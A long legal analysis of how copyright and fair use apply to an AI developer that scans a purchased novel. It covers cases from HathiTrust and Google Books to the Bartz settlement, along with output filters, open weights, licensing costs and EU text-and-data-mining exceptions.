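Nobody owns the word counts taken from a book, but producing them with software requires copying the book first. The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014) allowed copying for a very similar purpose. Several research universities had let Google scan the books in their libraries since 2004, and in 2008 thirteen universities announced HathiTrust, a shared collection of the digital copies. By the time of the ruling, it had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works.

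Anyone could search the whole collection. Unless the copyright owner had allowed more, the results showed only the page numbers where the search term appeared and how many times it appeared on each page, with no text from the book.

The court called the searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use" because authors do not write books to make them searchable, and a list of page numbers is very different from a page of a novel. The libraries had to copy every book in full, since a search of half a book would miss words in the other half. The authors argued that each copy was a lost chance to sell a license for searching. The judges replied that lost fees count only when the new use substitutes for the book. They compared the search to a bad review, which may reduce a book's sales but does not replace the book.

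The authors also feared that hackers would steal the files and post them online. HathiTrust kept four copies of each work: one on a server in Michigan, one on a server in Indiana, and two on encrypted backup tapes disconnected from the internet. Only nine people had keys to the locked equipment racks. Staff needed a keycard and a biometric scan to enter the data centers, and software blocked any user who read pages as fast as a machine would. The authors offered almost no evidence to the contrary, so the Second Circuit saw no reason to expect a breach.

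Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's scans were fair use even though its security controls were much weaker than HathiTrust's. But a developer that wants to rely on *HathiTrust* should keep its scan secure, even if it publishes only a word table.

### Google's snippets

Google ran a similar search, but for profit, and let users see some of the text. In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), three authors objected to the scanning and the display. Google had scanned more than 20 million books from major research libraries without the copyright owners' permission. Most were nonfiction and out of print. Google extracted and indexed the text, and kept the page images to improve the text as its software got better.

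A user who entered a word saw which books contained it, how often it appeared in each, and a few short extracts, which Google called snippets. Google restricted the snippets in several ways:

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or three lines of a 24-line page.
- A search for one term showed at most three snippets from a book and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, even from another computer, brought up the same ones.
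- Google permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, which together made up about 22% of a book.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, because a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.
- It removed any book from snippet view if the copyright owner asked.

The authors' lawyers hired researchers to get around these limits. After weeks of searching, the researchers recovered less than 16% of any one of the plaintiffs' books, mostly in scattered pieces.

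Judge Pierre Leval, writing for the court, held that Google's copying was fair use. Google was giving people information about books, and the snippets made that information more useful. If a search finds 39 mentions of "Einstein" in a book, for example, a snippet can show whether the name refers to the physicist or to the author's cat. Leval was less concerned with how much Google had scanned than with how much the public could see. He added that showing a continuous block of 16% of a book would raise "a very different question".

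He accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find the year, 1921, in a snippet from a biography and never buy the book. But the biographer doesn't own the date, and lost sales defeat fair use only if their effect on the market is significant. Few people would try to piece a book together from snippets, because buying a copy is cheap compared with the labor involved.

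The Second Circuit took the hacking argument more seriously as a matter of law, saying that a user who unreasonably exposed books to theft might lose a fair use defense. But Google kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet and guarded them as carefully as its own secrets. The authors' own security expert had praised Google's systems, and nobody had identified a theft.

The Google Books ruling helps the developer more than *HathiTrust* does, because Google was a commercial company and had not bought the books. If Google could scan a borrowed book to report how often a word occurs, a developer that bought its copy should be able to do the same. Ross lost even though its product did not show users Westlaw's text, but Ross competed with Westlaw, whereas a table of word counts does not compete with a novel.

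The fair use defense weakens quickly as a service shows more text. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit considered a service that recorded television broadcasts and let paying clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that the search function was useful in the same way as Google's book search, but held that the clips were not fair use because clients could watch nearly everything they wanted from Fox.

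The Copyright Alliance cites both decisions in its October brief in the OpenAI litigation and argues that *Google* is distinguishable from AI training. The argument is a good one for a chatbot, which can write pages that people read instead of a book, but it has little force for a list of word counts.

### Why a word table is not a derivative work

The authors suing Google also argued that search results were derivative works and so belonged to them. The statutory definition of a derivative work is mostly a list of examples, such as translations, films and condensations, but it ends with any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". Read literally, those words could cover a great deal, including the column of numbers a developer makes from a novel's text.

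Judge Leval read the examples together as cases where somebody presents the author's expression again in a different form, such as a film of a novel or a plush toy of a cartoon character. The right exists to stop people from escaping copyright by changing a book's form, and it doesn't give the author control over information about the book. He compared this to music, where a ringtone delivers some of a song's expression by playing its most popular part, but a service that tells people what key the song is in does not.

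The word "transform" is confusing here because courts also use "transformative" to describe copying that is more likely to be fair use. A French translation transforms every sentence of a novel, but it is a standard derivative work because it gives French readers the same story. A word-frequency table keeps none of the story. Judge Leval made nearly the same point about snippets when he wrote that revealing every word of a book in alphabetical order would be a poor substitute for it. The developer's table is such a list, with a count for each word.

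A more detailed table could amount to publishing the book's text. Suppose the novel contains "The harbor was quiet and nobody rang the bell", and the developer publishes every run of three words. The table would include "harbor was quiet", "was quiet and" and "quiet and nobody". Each run overlaps the next by two words, so a program could join them and recover the sentence. Three-word runs often repeat in a long novel, so the program could join many of them wrongly, but most runs of eight or ten words occur only once. A complete table of those would contain nearly the whole book, though out of order, and the developer could no longer say that it had published only statistics.

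Google's ngrams tool, which charts how often people have used a word or phrase over the centuries, avoids this problem by combining counts from millions of books. Google's downloadable files include phrases of up to five words and leave out any that occur fewer than 40 times in the collection. The developer can similarly publish single-word counts for the one novel and limit longer phrases to those that also occur in many other books.

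The developer can publish ordinary facts about the novel, such as its publisher, page count and publication date, as safely as the word counts. The same is true of facts that a nonfiction author reports, if the developer states them in its own words. Invented details, such as a fictional character's birthday, are riskier to publish.

### Facts that the author made up

*The Seinfeld Aptitude Test*, a quiz book by Beth Golub, had 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, including what George pretends to be to impress a woman (a marine biologist). Golub took notes while watching the show and used 84 of the 86 episodes broadcast by then. Castle Rock, which produced *Seinfeld*, sued her and her publisher and won.

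Walker (1998), in *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.*, upheld that result for the Second Circuit. Under *Feist*, Golub could freely have asked who played Elaine or how many days it took to film an episode. But a writer invented the scene in which Jerry puts a Pez dispenser on Elaine's leg during a piano recital, and Judge Walker called each such "fact" a piece of "fictitious expression". He conceded that nobody could reconstruct an episode from the quiz, but held that the test was whether Golub had taken enough protected expression, and that 643 pieces from one series were enough.

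Golub's fair use defense also failed, although some facts favored her. NBC, which broadcast *Seinfeld*, had asked for free copies of the book and given them away to promote the show. The show's executive producer had called the quiz "a fun little book", and the show's audience grew after the book came out. Judge Walker wrote that the quiz was meant to entertain the same fans in the same way, with no commentary on the show. Castle Rock had shown little interest in selling quiz books, but he held that it was entitled to leave that market empty. The defendants had to pay $403,000, stop selling the book and destroy their copies.

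Golub's side had a respectable argument about facts. Jerry does put the Pez dispenser on Elaine's leg in the real television program, just as "harbor" does occur 212 times in the novel, and anyone can check either statement. But a person could retell an entire novel as a series of true statements about what happens in it. If each statement were a fact that anyone could copy, the author would have no protection against the retelling. The court's ruling allows a few such statements and forbids a large collection, but leaves the boundary vague.

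AI developers often write questions about books to train or test a model. A published set of 600 questions about one novel would closely resemble Golub's quiz. A developer could defend it as a tool for testing reading comprehension, a purpose that Golub didn't have, but a buyer could still use it as a quiz. Three questions about each of 200 unrelated novels would be much safer. Judge Walker remarked that the defendants would have had a stronger case if they had taken a few fragments from each of 84 unrelated programs.

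### The Harry Potter lexicon

A reference guide has a better claim than a quiz to be useful in a new way, but its author can still copy too much. Steven Vander Ark ran a free website that catalogued the people, spells and creatures in J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. Rowling praised the site and admitted to checking facts on it while she was writing. She and Warner Bros., which owned the film rights, sued the publisher RDR Books when it planned to sell part of the site as a book.

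Patterson (2008), in *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. RDR Books*, found that most of the 2,437 alphabetical entries in the guide's manuscript contained quotations, close paraphrases, plot details or summaries of scenes. Rowling had described a witch's face as so lined that "it looked as though it had been draped in cobwebs", and the guide repeated the image almost word for word, without quotation marks. The eleven-page entry on Harry Potter covered the main events of all seven novels. The guide also took most of the content of two short companion books that Rowling had written for charity, one about magical animals and one about the sport of quidditch.

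RDR argued that its guide reported fictional facts and told readers where to find them, in a completely different order from the novels. Judge Patterson followed *Castle Rock* and replied that putting an invented detail in a reference book does not make it an unprotected fact. The guide's purpose could matter only to fair use.

Loeb & Loeb's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v RDR Books* (2008) explains that, in weighing fair use, Judge Patterson found RDR's guide transformative as to the novels because people would look things up in it rather than read it for entertainment. He found it only slightly transformative as to the companion books, which were already reference guides of a kind. But Vander Ark had copied more of Rowling's language than a reference guide needed, and the fair use defense failed. The judge permanently barred publication and awarded $6,750, the statutory minimum of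 $750 for each of the nine books.

He also held that the guide was not a derivative work, although it infringed the reproduction right. The Digital Media Law Project's *Judge Rejects Fair Use Defense in Harry Potter Lexicon Case* called this part of the ruling "rather strange" and internally inconsistent. The criticism is partly fair, because the statute lists condensations as derivative works and the guide condensed a good deal of plot. But the two rights cover different acts, and someone can copy an author's sentences into a catalogue without producing another version of the story. The distinction gives the developer little protection, since RDR won on the derivative-work right and still could not publish.

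Vander Ark revised the guide, and RDR published the new version in 2009. Given the first manuscript's problems, a developer that wants to publish a guide to the novel it bought should write the entries in its own words, mark and limit its quotations, add some analysis, and leave out details that a reader doesn't need in order to find or understand a passage. It should be especially careful if the novelist already sells a guide.

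### Summaries of novels by ChatGPT

Lemley and Cooper note that in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed the plaintiff authors' initial theory that every output of a model trained on their books is an infringing derivative work. An email drafted by ChatGPT does not infringe a novel merely because the novel was in the training data. To show that an output such as a plot summary infringes, an author has to compare it with a particular book.

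On October 27, 2025, Judge Stein refused to dismiss a claim by authors in the New York litigation that some of ChatGPT's outputs infringed their novels. One output was a detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The judge thought a reasonable jury could find it substantially similar to the novel because it recounted the plot and characters and conveyed some of the book's tone. He did not decide whether the summary infringed, and he left fair use for later.

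The ruling follows naturally from the Second Circuit's *Twin Peaks v. Publications International* (1993). The court held that a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* infringed by recounting the first eight episodes over 46 pages, with every plot twist in the original order. But ChatGPT's summaries are usually a few hundred words long, and encyclopedias and reviews have published summaries of that length for generations. If all of these look like infringement at the start of a case, their writers depend on fair use. A critic can usually show that the summary supports a judgment about the book. A chatbot's developer has a harder time justifying a summary that gives only the plot, although it can argue that readers use summaries to choose books or refresh their memories.

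In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court let news publishers pursue a similar claim against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The publishers alleged that Cohere's summaries went well beyond stating facts and followed the expression in their articles closely enough to substitute for the articles. Neither ruling finally decided that a summary infringed copyright.

For now, the length and detail of a summary are the best guides to whether it infringes. A sentence such as "A harbormaster's daughter uncovers a smuggling ring" states little more than an idea, and the developer can publish it safely. A chapter-by-chapter retelling that people could read instead of the novel is likely to infringe. A one-page summary that gives away the ending falls in between, and a developer that publishes it should have a reason for including each detail.

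### Filters on a hosted model

Summaries also show the limits of output filters. In *Bartz*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's filters screened both users' prompts and the models' responses. Judge Alsup's ruling depended partly on the authors' text not reaching users.

Google kept its scans in a similar way. It held the full text, and its software limited what the public could see. Judge Leval repeatedly limited his approval to snippet view as Google then ran it, so the restrictions were part of what made the use fair. A developer that hosts its model can likewise cite its filter in arguing that its use is fair, as long as the filter works. If someone finds a prompt that gets around the filter, the developer can fix it the same day, just as Google could remove a book from snippet view.

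A filter that looks for matching sentences will not stop a detailed summary in new words. It also needs something to compare the model's output with, which could be a full copy of the novel or a set of short digital fingerprints made from it. Judge Alsup did not rule on books copied for filtering software because neither side had raised the question. A developer has a strong argument that such a copy is fair use, because its only purpose is to protect the copyright owner, but the developer should keep it separate from the training files.

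### Publishing the weights

Openly released model weights do not include the filter, and the developer cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them. The developer can attach a license that forbids extracting books, but someone who wants the text may ignore it.

If the weights contain a copy of the novel, each person who downloads them makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that this is true even if nobody ever prompts the model for the text, though they add that the copy may still be fair use. Statutory damages are set per work, so 100,000 downloads would not multiply the award against the developer for one novel by 100,000. But a company that downloads the model to its own server may need its own defense for the copy it makes.

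Google also let each library download full scans of the books it had supplied, and libraries downloaded at least 2.7 million. The Second Circuit allowed this because each library already owned the book, could have scanned it for the same purpose, and had promised to respect copyright and keep the file from spreading. A developer that shares weights with a few partners under a similar contract can cite this part of the ruling, though most of its partners will not own the novel. A developer that posts the weights for everyone has no such contract and cannot count on recipients owning the novel.

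The results of the memorization test therefore matter much more for an open release than for a hosted model. If the test recovers only a famous quotation and a few scattered phrases, the public gets less of the novel from the weights than it got from Google's snippets. Judge Leval's point about cost also applies, since nobody would go to the trouble of extracting those fragments to avoid buying a paperback. But if a few opening words can prompt the model to produce nearly the whole novel, as they did for Harry Potter in Llama 3.1 70B, the developer has in effect published the book.

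Meta's success in *Kadrey* does not remove this risk, because Judge Chhabria was not considering a novel that Llama could recite.

Developers still have a serious argument for releasing model weights openly. Outside researchers can examine an open model, small companies can build on it, and Cooper and colleagues needed access to the weights to measure how much of certain books models had memorized. A court could count these as public benefits when it weighs fair use. The counterargument is that almost none of these benefits depend on the model being able to recite one particular novel. A developer that finds its model has memorized the novel could keep the weights private, filter the model's output, and release another model trained without the book.

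### The scan and the people who want to check the table

The developer has almost no defense for posting the scan itself. Judge Leval wrote that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had made its digitized books available to the public. The Internet Archive later lost a lawsuit over lending scans. The main exception is access for people with disabilities. HathiTrust gave full texts to readers whose certified disabilities kept them from using print, and the Second Circuit held that this was fair use even though it was not transformative. The developer could not use that ruling to justify posting the scan for everyone.

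Researchers may still reasonably want the text, because they cannot easily check a frequency table without it. The developer can publish its counting program along with the novel's title and ISBN, the number that identifies the edition. A skeptical researcher can then buy the same paperback, scan it and run the program, and should find "harbor" 212 times unless one of the scans has an error. The developer could also let people submit words and receive counts, as HathiTrust did.

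## How long the permission lasts

The developer will own the paperback until it sells or shreds it, but its right to keep the scan, its defense for training another model on the novel and its right to go on releasing the first model could each end at a different time. If a researcher questions the word table in ten years, the developer will want to look at the scan again. By then it may also want to train another model on the novel, and people may still be downloading the first one.

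These questions no longer matter once the copyright expires. A novel published in 1994 generally stays in copyright for 70 years after the author's death. If the author dies in 2040, the developer has to wait until 2111.

### Keeping the scan

In *Bartz*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave a scan the same standing as the purchased book it replaced. Judge Alsup wrote that someone who buys a textbook "owes no further accounting for keeping the copy". He set no date for deleting the scans, although he knew that Anthropic planned to "store everything forever". But he denied the company "an order blessing all copying" it had done since obtaining the books. European law, by contrast, limits how long a developer may keep copies made for data mining.

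How long a developer can justify keeping a scan depends on why it has the scan. If the scan replaced a shredded paperback, the justification lasts as long as a library might want the book. If the developer resold the paperback and defends the scan only as a step in training, the justification ends when the training does.

In a footnote about a plagiarism checker, Judge Alsup touched on how long the permission lasts. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the Fourth Circuit allowed a company to archive students' papers because its software compared each new paper with the old ones. The service could not work without a permanent archive. Alsup noted that training a language model does not require anyone to keep a library copy forever.

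A developer may have other lasting reasons to keep the text, such as running a filter that blocks long quotations or testing whether a later model has memorized the novel. These are good reasons if the developer does those things. The possibility that the text might be useful one day is a much weaker reason, and is close to the explanation Judge Alsup rejected for the pirated books.

Storing a file does not infringe by itself, but moving it to a new server makes another copy, and most companies will do that within ten years. Ordinary backups should cause little legal trouble, since the Second Circuit accepted the four copies of each book that HathiTrust kept.

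### Using the same file again

Courts judge each use separately, so a ruling that one use of a file is fair does not make every later use lawful. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court ruled only on the licensing of one Warhol portrait to a magazine and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portrait. Judge Alsup applied the same principle to books when he wrote that "the same copy can be used one way, then another", with different results.

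Suppose the developer trains a general chatbot on the novel in 2027. In 2028 it uses the same scan to train a program that writes thrillers for the novelist's readers, and in 2029 it sells the cleaned text to another company. The two San Francisco rulings support the first use. The second use is more like Ross's, because the program competes directly with the novel. The third use has almost no defense, because the developer is selling copies of the book.

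Even an identical training run may be harder to defend later, because the fourth fair use factor concerns the market, which can change. If most publishers sold training licenses for novels by 2029, a court that followed *Texaco* could count the lost fee against a 2029 run, though it might not have counted it against the same run in 2027. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025, updated October 2026) lists existing agreements to support its claim that such a market already exists. But Rob Kelly, who tracks 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). A long list of AI deals is therefore weak evidence of a market for training.

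A developer can reasonably ask a court not to weigh the four fair use factors again every time a training run restarts. Engineers may restart one run ten times because of software faults, and repeating the analysis each time would be silly. A new product or a new kind of customer is a better reason to repeat it.

Judge Alsup wrote that if Claude's outputs "were ever to become infringing, Authors could bring such a case". A developer that wins a lawsuit over training and then removes its output filter could still lose a later one over what the model writes.

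### Releasing the model for years

The developer needs a defense for releasing the weights only if they contain the novelist's expression. In that case, it needs the defense for as long as it offers the weights.

A finished product can outlast the permission it was made under, as Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* did. Cornell Woolrich sold the film rights in a short story and promised to extend the deal when he renewed his copyright, but he died before he could. In *Stewart v. Abend* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the owner of the renewed copyright could object to further distribution of the film because it still used the story's expression. The comparison applies to a model that can recite the novel, but not to one that has learned only how thrillers build suspense.

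### Three years to sue

Under section 507(b) of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner must sue within three years after a claim accrues. Each infringing act has its own three-year period. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), a screenwriter's daughter sued over the film *Raging Bull* 18 years after renewing a copyright. The Supreme Court still let her seek damages for infringement in the three years before she sued.

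Suppose the developer scans the novel in January 2027, trains on it in March, and offers the weights for download until December 2030. If each three-year period to sue starts with the act, the novelist has until January 2030 to sue over the scan and March 2030 to sue over the training. If the weights contain the novel, the novelist could sue over the last download until December 2033. A new period starts if the developer copies the scan into another training set, but not if it only keeps the scan on a disk.

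Most federal appeals courts start the three years when the owner discovers the infringement, or reasonably should have. A novelist cannot see into a developer's private storage, so if the developer keeps its scanning secret, the period might not begin for years, and the developer could be sued long after the scan. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner whose claim is timely under this rule can recover damages even for infringement more than three years old, though it did not decide whether the rule itself is correct.

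### Damages and the fate of the model

The $750 minimum for statutory damages can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. The $150,000 maximum applies to willful infringement. Since the award is per work, a developer that used the novel in four training runs doesn't owe four times as much. But if it infringes again after the judgment, the novelist can sue again.

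The novelist may also want the model destroyed. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of models and training sets that incorporated its articles. Section 503 lets a court impound disputed copies during a case and order their destruction in its final judgment. This power covers infringing copies as well as plates, molds, masters and "other articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced.

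If the weights hold most of the novel, a court could treat them as an infringing copy, or as something like a printing plate. The case is harder if the model retains nothing recoverable but its training was not fair use. Section 503 clearly covers the training files, but the novelist would have to stretch its wording to cover the weights. The novelist could instead seek an injunction under section 502 and argue that the developer should not keep what it gained by infringing.

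There is some precedent for deleting models, though not in copyright law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Everalbum agreed to this in a settlement, so no court decided whether the remedy was justified.

A court with the power to order a model withdrawn may decline to do so. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts also follow in copyright, the owner must show irreparable harm that money cannot adequately compensate, and the court considers the hardship to each side and the public interest. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit refused to block *Rear Window*, partly because the public would have lost the film, and left the owner of the story it was based on to seek money. A developer whose model was trained on hundreds of thousands of books has an even stronger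 argument, because one novel contributed so little to the model.

The novelist has the strongest case for a court order if the model recites the book on request, because damages for past copies would not prevent new ones. Even then, a judge might first try a narrower order, such as requiring a filter on a hosted model or giving the developer six months to replace the model. If the weights are open, a judge can order the developer to stop offering them but cannot retrieve every copy that people already have.

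The novelist should also not wait too long to ask. In *Petrella*, the Supreme Court said that in extraordinary circumstances an owner's delay could limit relief such as an injunction. A judge is less likely to order a model destroyed if the novelist waited while thousands of businesses came to depend on it.

### The *Bartz* settlement

Anthropic faced these remedies when Judge Alsup sent the claims over its pirated library to trial. The company settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, covering 482,460 works. Damages for that many works would have ranged from about $362 million, at the usual minimum of $750 each, to about $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 each.

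Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she noted that copyright owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, by April. The owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out in time. She thought the authors had faced a real risk of losing at trial, and that even a multibillion-dollar verdict might not have survived an appeal.

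She put the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they were then requesting to $101.6 million, and allowed about $21 million for past and future expenses. Before any interest, that leaves roughly $1.38 billion, or about $3,130 for each work claimed by April if the administrator approves all those claims. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, puts the payment at $3,100 per title and reports that some authors consider it small compensation for a continuing threat.

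An author may not get all of that, because the money for each book is shared by everyone who owns the relevant rights, often an author and a publisher. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to give up their claims on books that had long been out of print. It also asked them to compensate authors whose books they had failed to register, because the settlement covers only books registered with the Copyright Office in time. Copyright owners whose books are outside the settlement keep their claims.

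The payments also come in stages. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gave the week of November 23, 2026 as the expected date for the first payments. These were to cover about 70% of each award, with the rest to follow Anthropic's final contribution. Two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, but under the settlement's terms, an appeal over fees alone does not delay the settlement's effective date.

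In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic promised to destroy the files it had downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them. It had 30 days from final judgment to do so, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The promise does not cover Books3, the other pirated collection. The agreement expressly lets Anthropic keep its scans of the same titles, so the company might have to delete a pirated e-book of a novel but could keep a scan with the same words.

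The authors and publishers gave up their claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning, retention and training, but only for the listed works and for conduct up to August 25, 2025. This protects Anthropic's past scanning of those books even if a higher court later rejects Judge Alsup's reasoning about format changes. The agreement does not license future scanning or training, and it releases no claims about the output of AI models. If Anthropic copies one of those scans into a new training set in 2027, it will have to rely on fair use again.

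The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete any models. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of its commercially released models. One author objected that the company should have to delete its models, and another wanted it to stop training on scanned books. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled both objections because they asked for more than the settlement covered, so she did not decide whether a court could have ordered either remedy after a trial.

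### Training licenses that expire

A developer that doesn't want to depend on fair use can pay for a license, but the license usually lasts for a limited time. In November 2024 HarperCollins began asking authors to let an AI company train on some of their older nonfiction books. The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* identified the company as Microsoft. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported a three-year term and a fee of $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. An offer letter seen by the news agency AFP and described in Fortune (2024) proposed $2,500 per book for up to three years of training.

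The license also limits how much of a book the model can output. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the limits include 200 consecutive words and 5% of the book's text, and the AI company promised not to take text from pirate sites. The developer that bought a used paperback made no such promises, but it has no written permission to show a judge.

The Guild welcomed HarperCollins's decision to ask each author, but thought half the fee was far too much for the publisher. It argued that a typical trade contract gives the publisher rights to books and excerpts but leaves AI training rights with the author, so the publisher should get roughly an agent's commission, plus something for preparing the files.

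If a three-year training license limits only when the developer may train, the developer can keep selling a model it finished in the last month. If the license also covers use of the model, the developer has to withdraw or retrain it when the license ends, which would be very expensive for a model trained on thousands of books with different expiry dates. A developer should settle in the contract which of these applies and whether it must delete the text.

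Once the license expires, the developer could buy a used paperback and claim fair use, unless it had promised not to. But having paid $5,000 for a three-year training license, it would have difficulty arguing in court that nobody sells permission to train.

Arcadia Publishing, which specializes in local history, licensed its catalog to an unnamed technology company and let authors opt out. The Romance Studio's *Arcadia Publishing Strikes Controversial AI Deal, Offers Authors Payment and Opt-Out Option*, citing Slate, reports that most authors received $340 per book and that one showed proof of $205. On the marketplace Bookpact, publishers choose which titles to offer and for which uses, such as training, translation or summarization. AI companies then bid title by title, Publishers Lunch reports. A developer that licensed a book only for training would need a new deal to sell summaries of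 it, even if the training license had not yet expired.

### The cost of 100,000 titles

For a developer that wants 100,000 books instead of one, the table compares buying used copies, licensing the books, and paying damages at about the level of the *Bartz* settlement.

| Route | Assumptions | Total | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used copies | $6 per book delivered, $4 to scan it | $1 million | Booksellers, carriers and scanning contractors |
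| Three-year license, HarperCollins price | $5,000 per title, files included | $500 million | Authors and publishers, half each |
| License, Arcadia price | $340 per title for the author and the same for the publisher | $68 million | Authors and publishers, half each |
| Settlement-level liability | $3,000 per title, every title registered in time and covered | $300 million | Authors and publishers, after lawyers' fees and costs |

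The prices for used books and scanning are guesses, but actual prices would have to be 68 times higher for buying to cost as much as the cheaper license. Even if 5,000 of the titles were rare and cost $100 each, the developer would spend only about $1.5 million in total. The publisher's share in the Arcadia row is also a guess, based on the equal split in the HarperCollins deal.

The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training* reports a claim in court documents that Apple expanded its scanning of printed books after finding it cheaper to buy and digitize them than to license e-books from publishers.

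At HarperCollins's price, a license costs more than buying used copies, training on them and then losing a lawsuit at the settlement rate. Three years of permission would cost $500 million, while the used copies and a payment of $3,000 per title would cost $301 million, of which the payment is $300 million. Training for nine years would take two renewals, bringing the license to $1.5 billion if the price stayed the same. At the Arcadia price, if a single term is enough, buying has the lower expected cost only if the chance of having to pay the $300 million is below about 22%.

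These figures understate the cost of liability in some ways. They leave out the developer's legal fees and the possibility that a judge orders a model withdrawn. A court could also award far more than $3,000 per title. Without finding willful infringement, it can award up to $30,000 per title, which would total $3 billion. If the chance of such an award were above about 17%, even the HarperCollins price would be worth paying. But the $3,000 figure comes from a case about pirated books, and Anthropic won on the books it had bought, so a developer that keeps its receipts might reasonably expect to settle for less.

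The developer's choice of route matters more to authors than these totals suggest. Authors earn nothing from used copies and would earn little from new ones. If the developer bought all 100,000 books as new paperbacks at $18 each, it would spend $1.8 million before scanning. At a 7.5% royalty, the authors would share $135,000, compared with $250 million under the HarperCollins terms.

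## How the answer changes outside the United States

An American developer that relies on fair use may wait years for a court to decide whether its copying was fair. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore have each passed a text and data mining exception, which permits people to copy works for computer analysis and sets the conditions in advance. A country's copyright law normally governs the copying done there, so a developer can partly choose which rules apply by choosing where to put its scanners and servers.

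None of the four legal systems gives the buyer of a novel a general right to copy it. But three of them let people mine a work for data only if they have lawful access to it, and a receipt for the book is good evidence of that access.

### Used software and used e-books

European law calls the first-sale doctrine "exhaustion" and applies it only to copies first sold in Europe by the copyright owner or with the owner's consent. A developer that ships used American paperbacks to Germany and scans them there could infringe the distribution right by reselling the physical books in Germany.

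In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer who pays once for permanent use of downloaded software has bought the copy, even if the contract calls the deal a license. Oracle let customers download its database software and keep it indefinitely under nontransferable licenses. UsedSoft bought unwanted licenses and resold them, and its customers downloaded the software from Oracle's website. Because the first sale exhausted Oracle's right to control resale, its ban on transfers could not stop the resale, as long as the first customer made its own copy unusable.

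This is nearly the opposite of *Vernor v. Autodesk*, where Autodesk's restrictions made its customer a licensee. The European judges also allowed the second buyer to download the program, because the software directive lets a lawful acquirer make the copies needed to use a program for its intended purpose. The purchase therefore does carry a right to copy, but that right covers running the program and comes from a statute that applies only to software.

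Tom Kabinet, a Dutch company, tried to extend the rule to e-books by running an online market for used copies. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in *NUV v Tom Kabinet* (2019), holding that supplying an e-book by download for permanent use is communication to the public, a right that a sale does not exhaust. A used e-book is as good as a new one and costs almost nothing to pass on, so the judges thought a secondhand market would hurt publishers more than one in paper books. They also noted that nothing on the site ensured that only one person at a time could use each copy.

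The argument that one file merely replaces one book is weaker under European law than it was in *Bartz*. In *Art & Allposters v. Pictoright* (2015), a company transferred the ink from paper posters to canvas, which left the paper blank. The number of pictures stayed the same, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that exhaustion did not cover the canvas, because it was a new object that the copyright owner had not agreed to sell. Shredding a paperback would probably not excuse scanning it in Europe either. The developer needs an exception to the reproduction right.

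### Articles 3 and 4

The 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market requires every member state to provide two such exceptions. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes the directive's definition of text and data mining as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data "in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Counting the word "harbor" plainly fits that definition, but whether training a language model does is more contested.

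Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access to the works and must store their copies securely, but may keep them for research, including to verify results. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids this mining is unenforceable under Article 7. A company cannot easily use this exception by funding a laboratory, because the directive excludes an organization if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

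Article 4 lets anyone mine works, including for profit, on less generous terms:

- The work must be lawfully accessible. The paperback qualifies, and a library book probably does too, so a purchase is sufficient but not necessary.
- The copyright owner must not have expressly reserved the use, which is the opt-out.
- The developer may keep its copies only for as long as text and data mining requires. Germany's version tells it to delete them after that.

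Article 7 of the EU's copyright directive does not stop contracts from forbidding the text and data mining that Article 4 allows. An e-book store can therefore forbid mining in its terms, while a secondhand paperback comes with no such terms.

The retention limit could matter more to the developer than the opt-out, since the developer wants to keep the scan for later use. It could argue that mining continues for as long as it keeps training models on the novel. That argument has some merit if the developer has a definite training program, but if a vague intention to train again were enough, the developer could keep the scan indefinitely. Article 3 expressly lets a university keep its scan to check published results, but Article 4 has no equivalent. The developer can reduce the problem by keeping the paperback, which it can scan again if the exception still applies.

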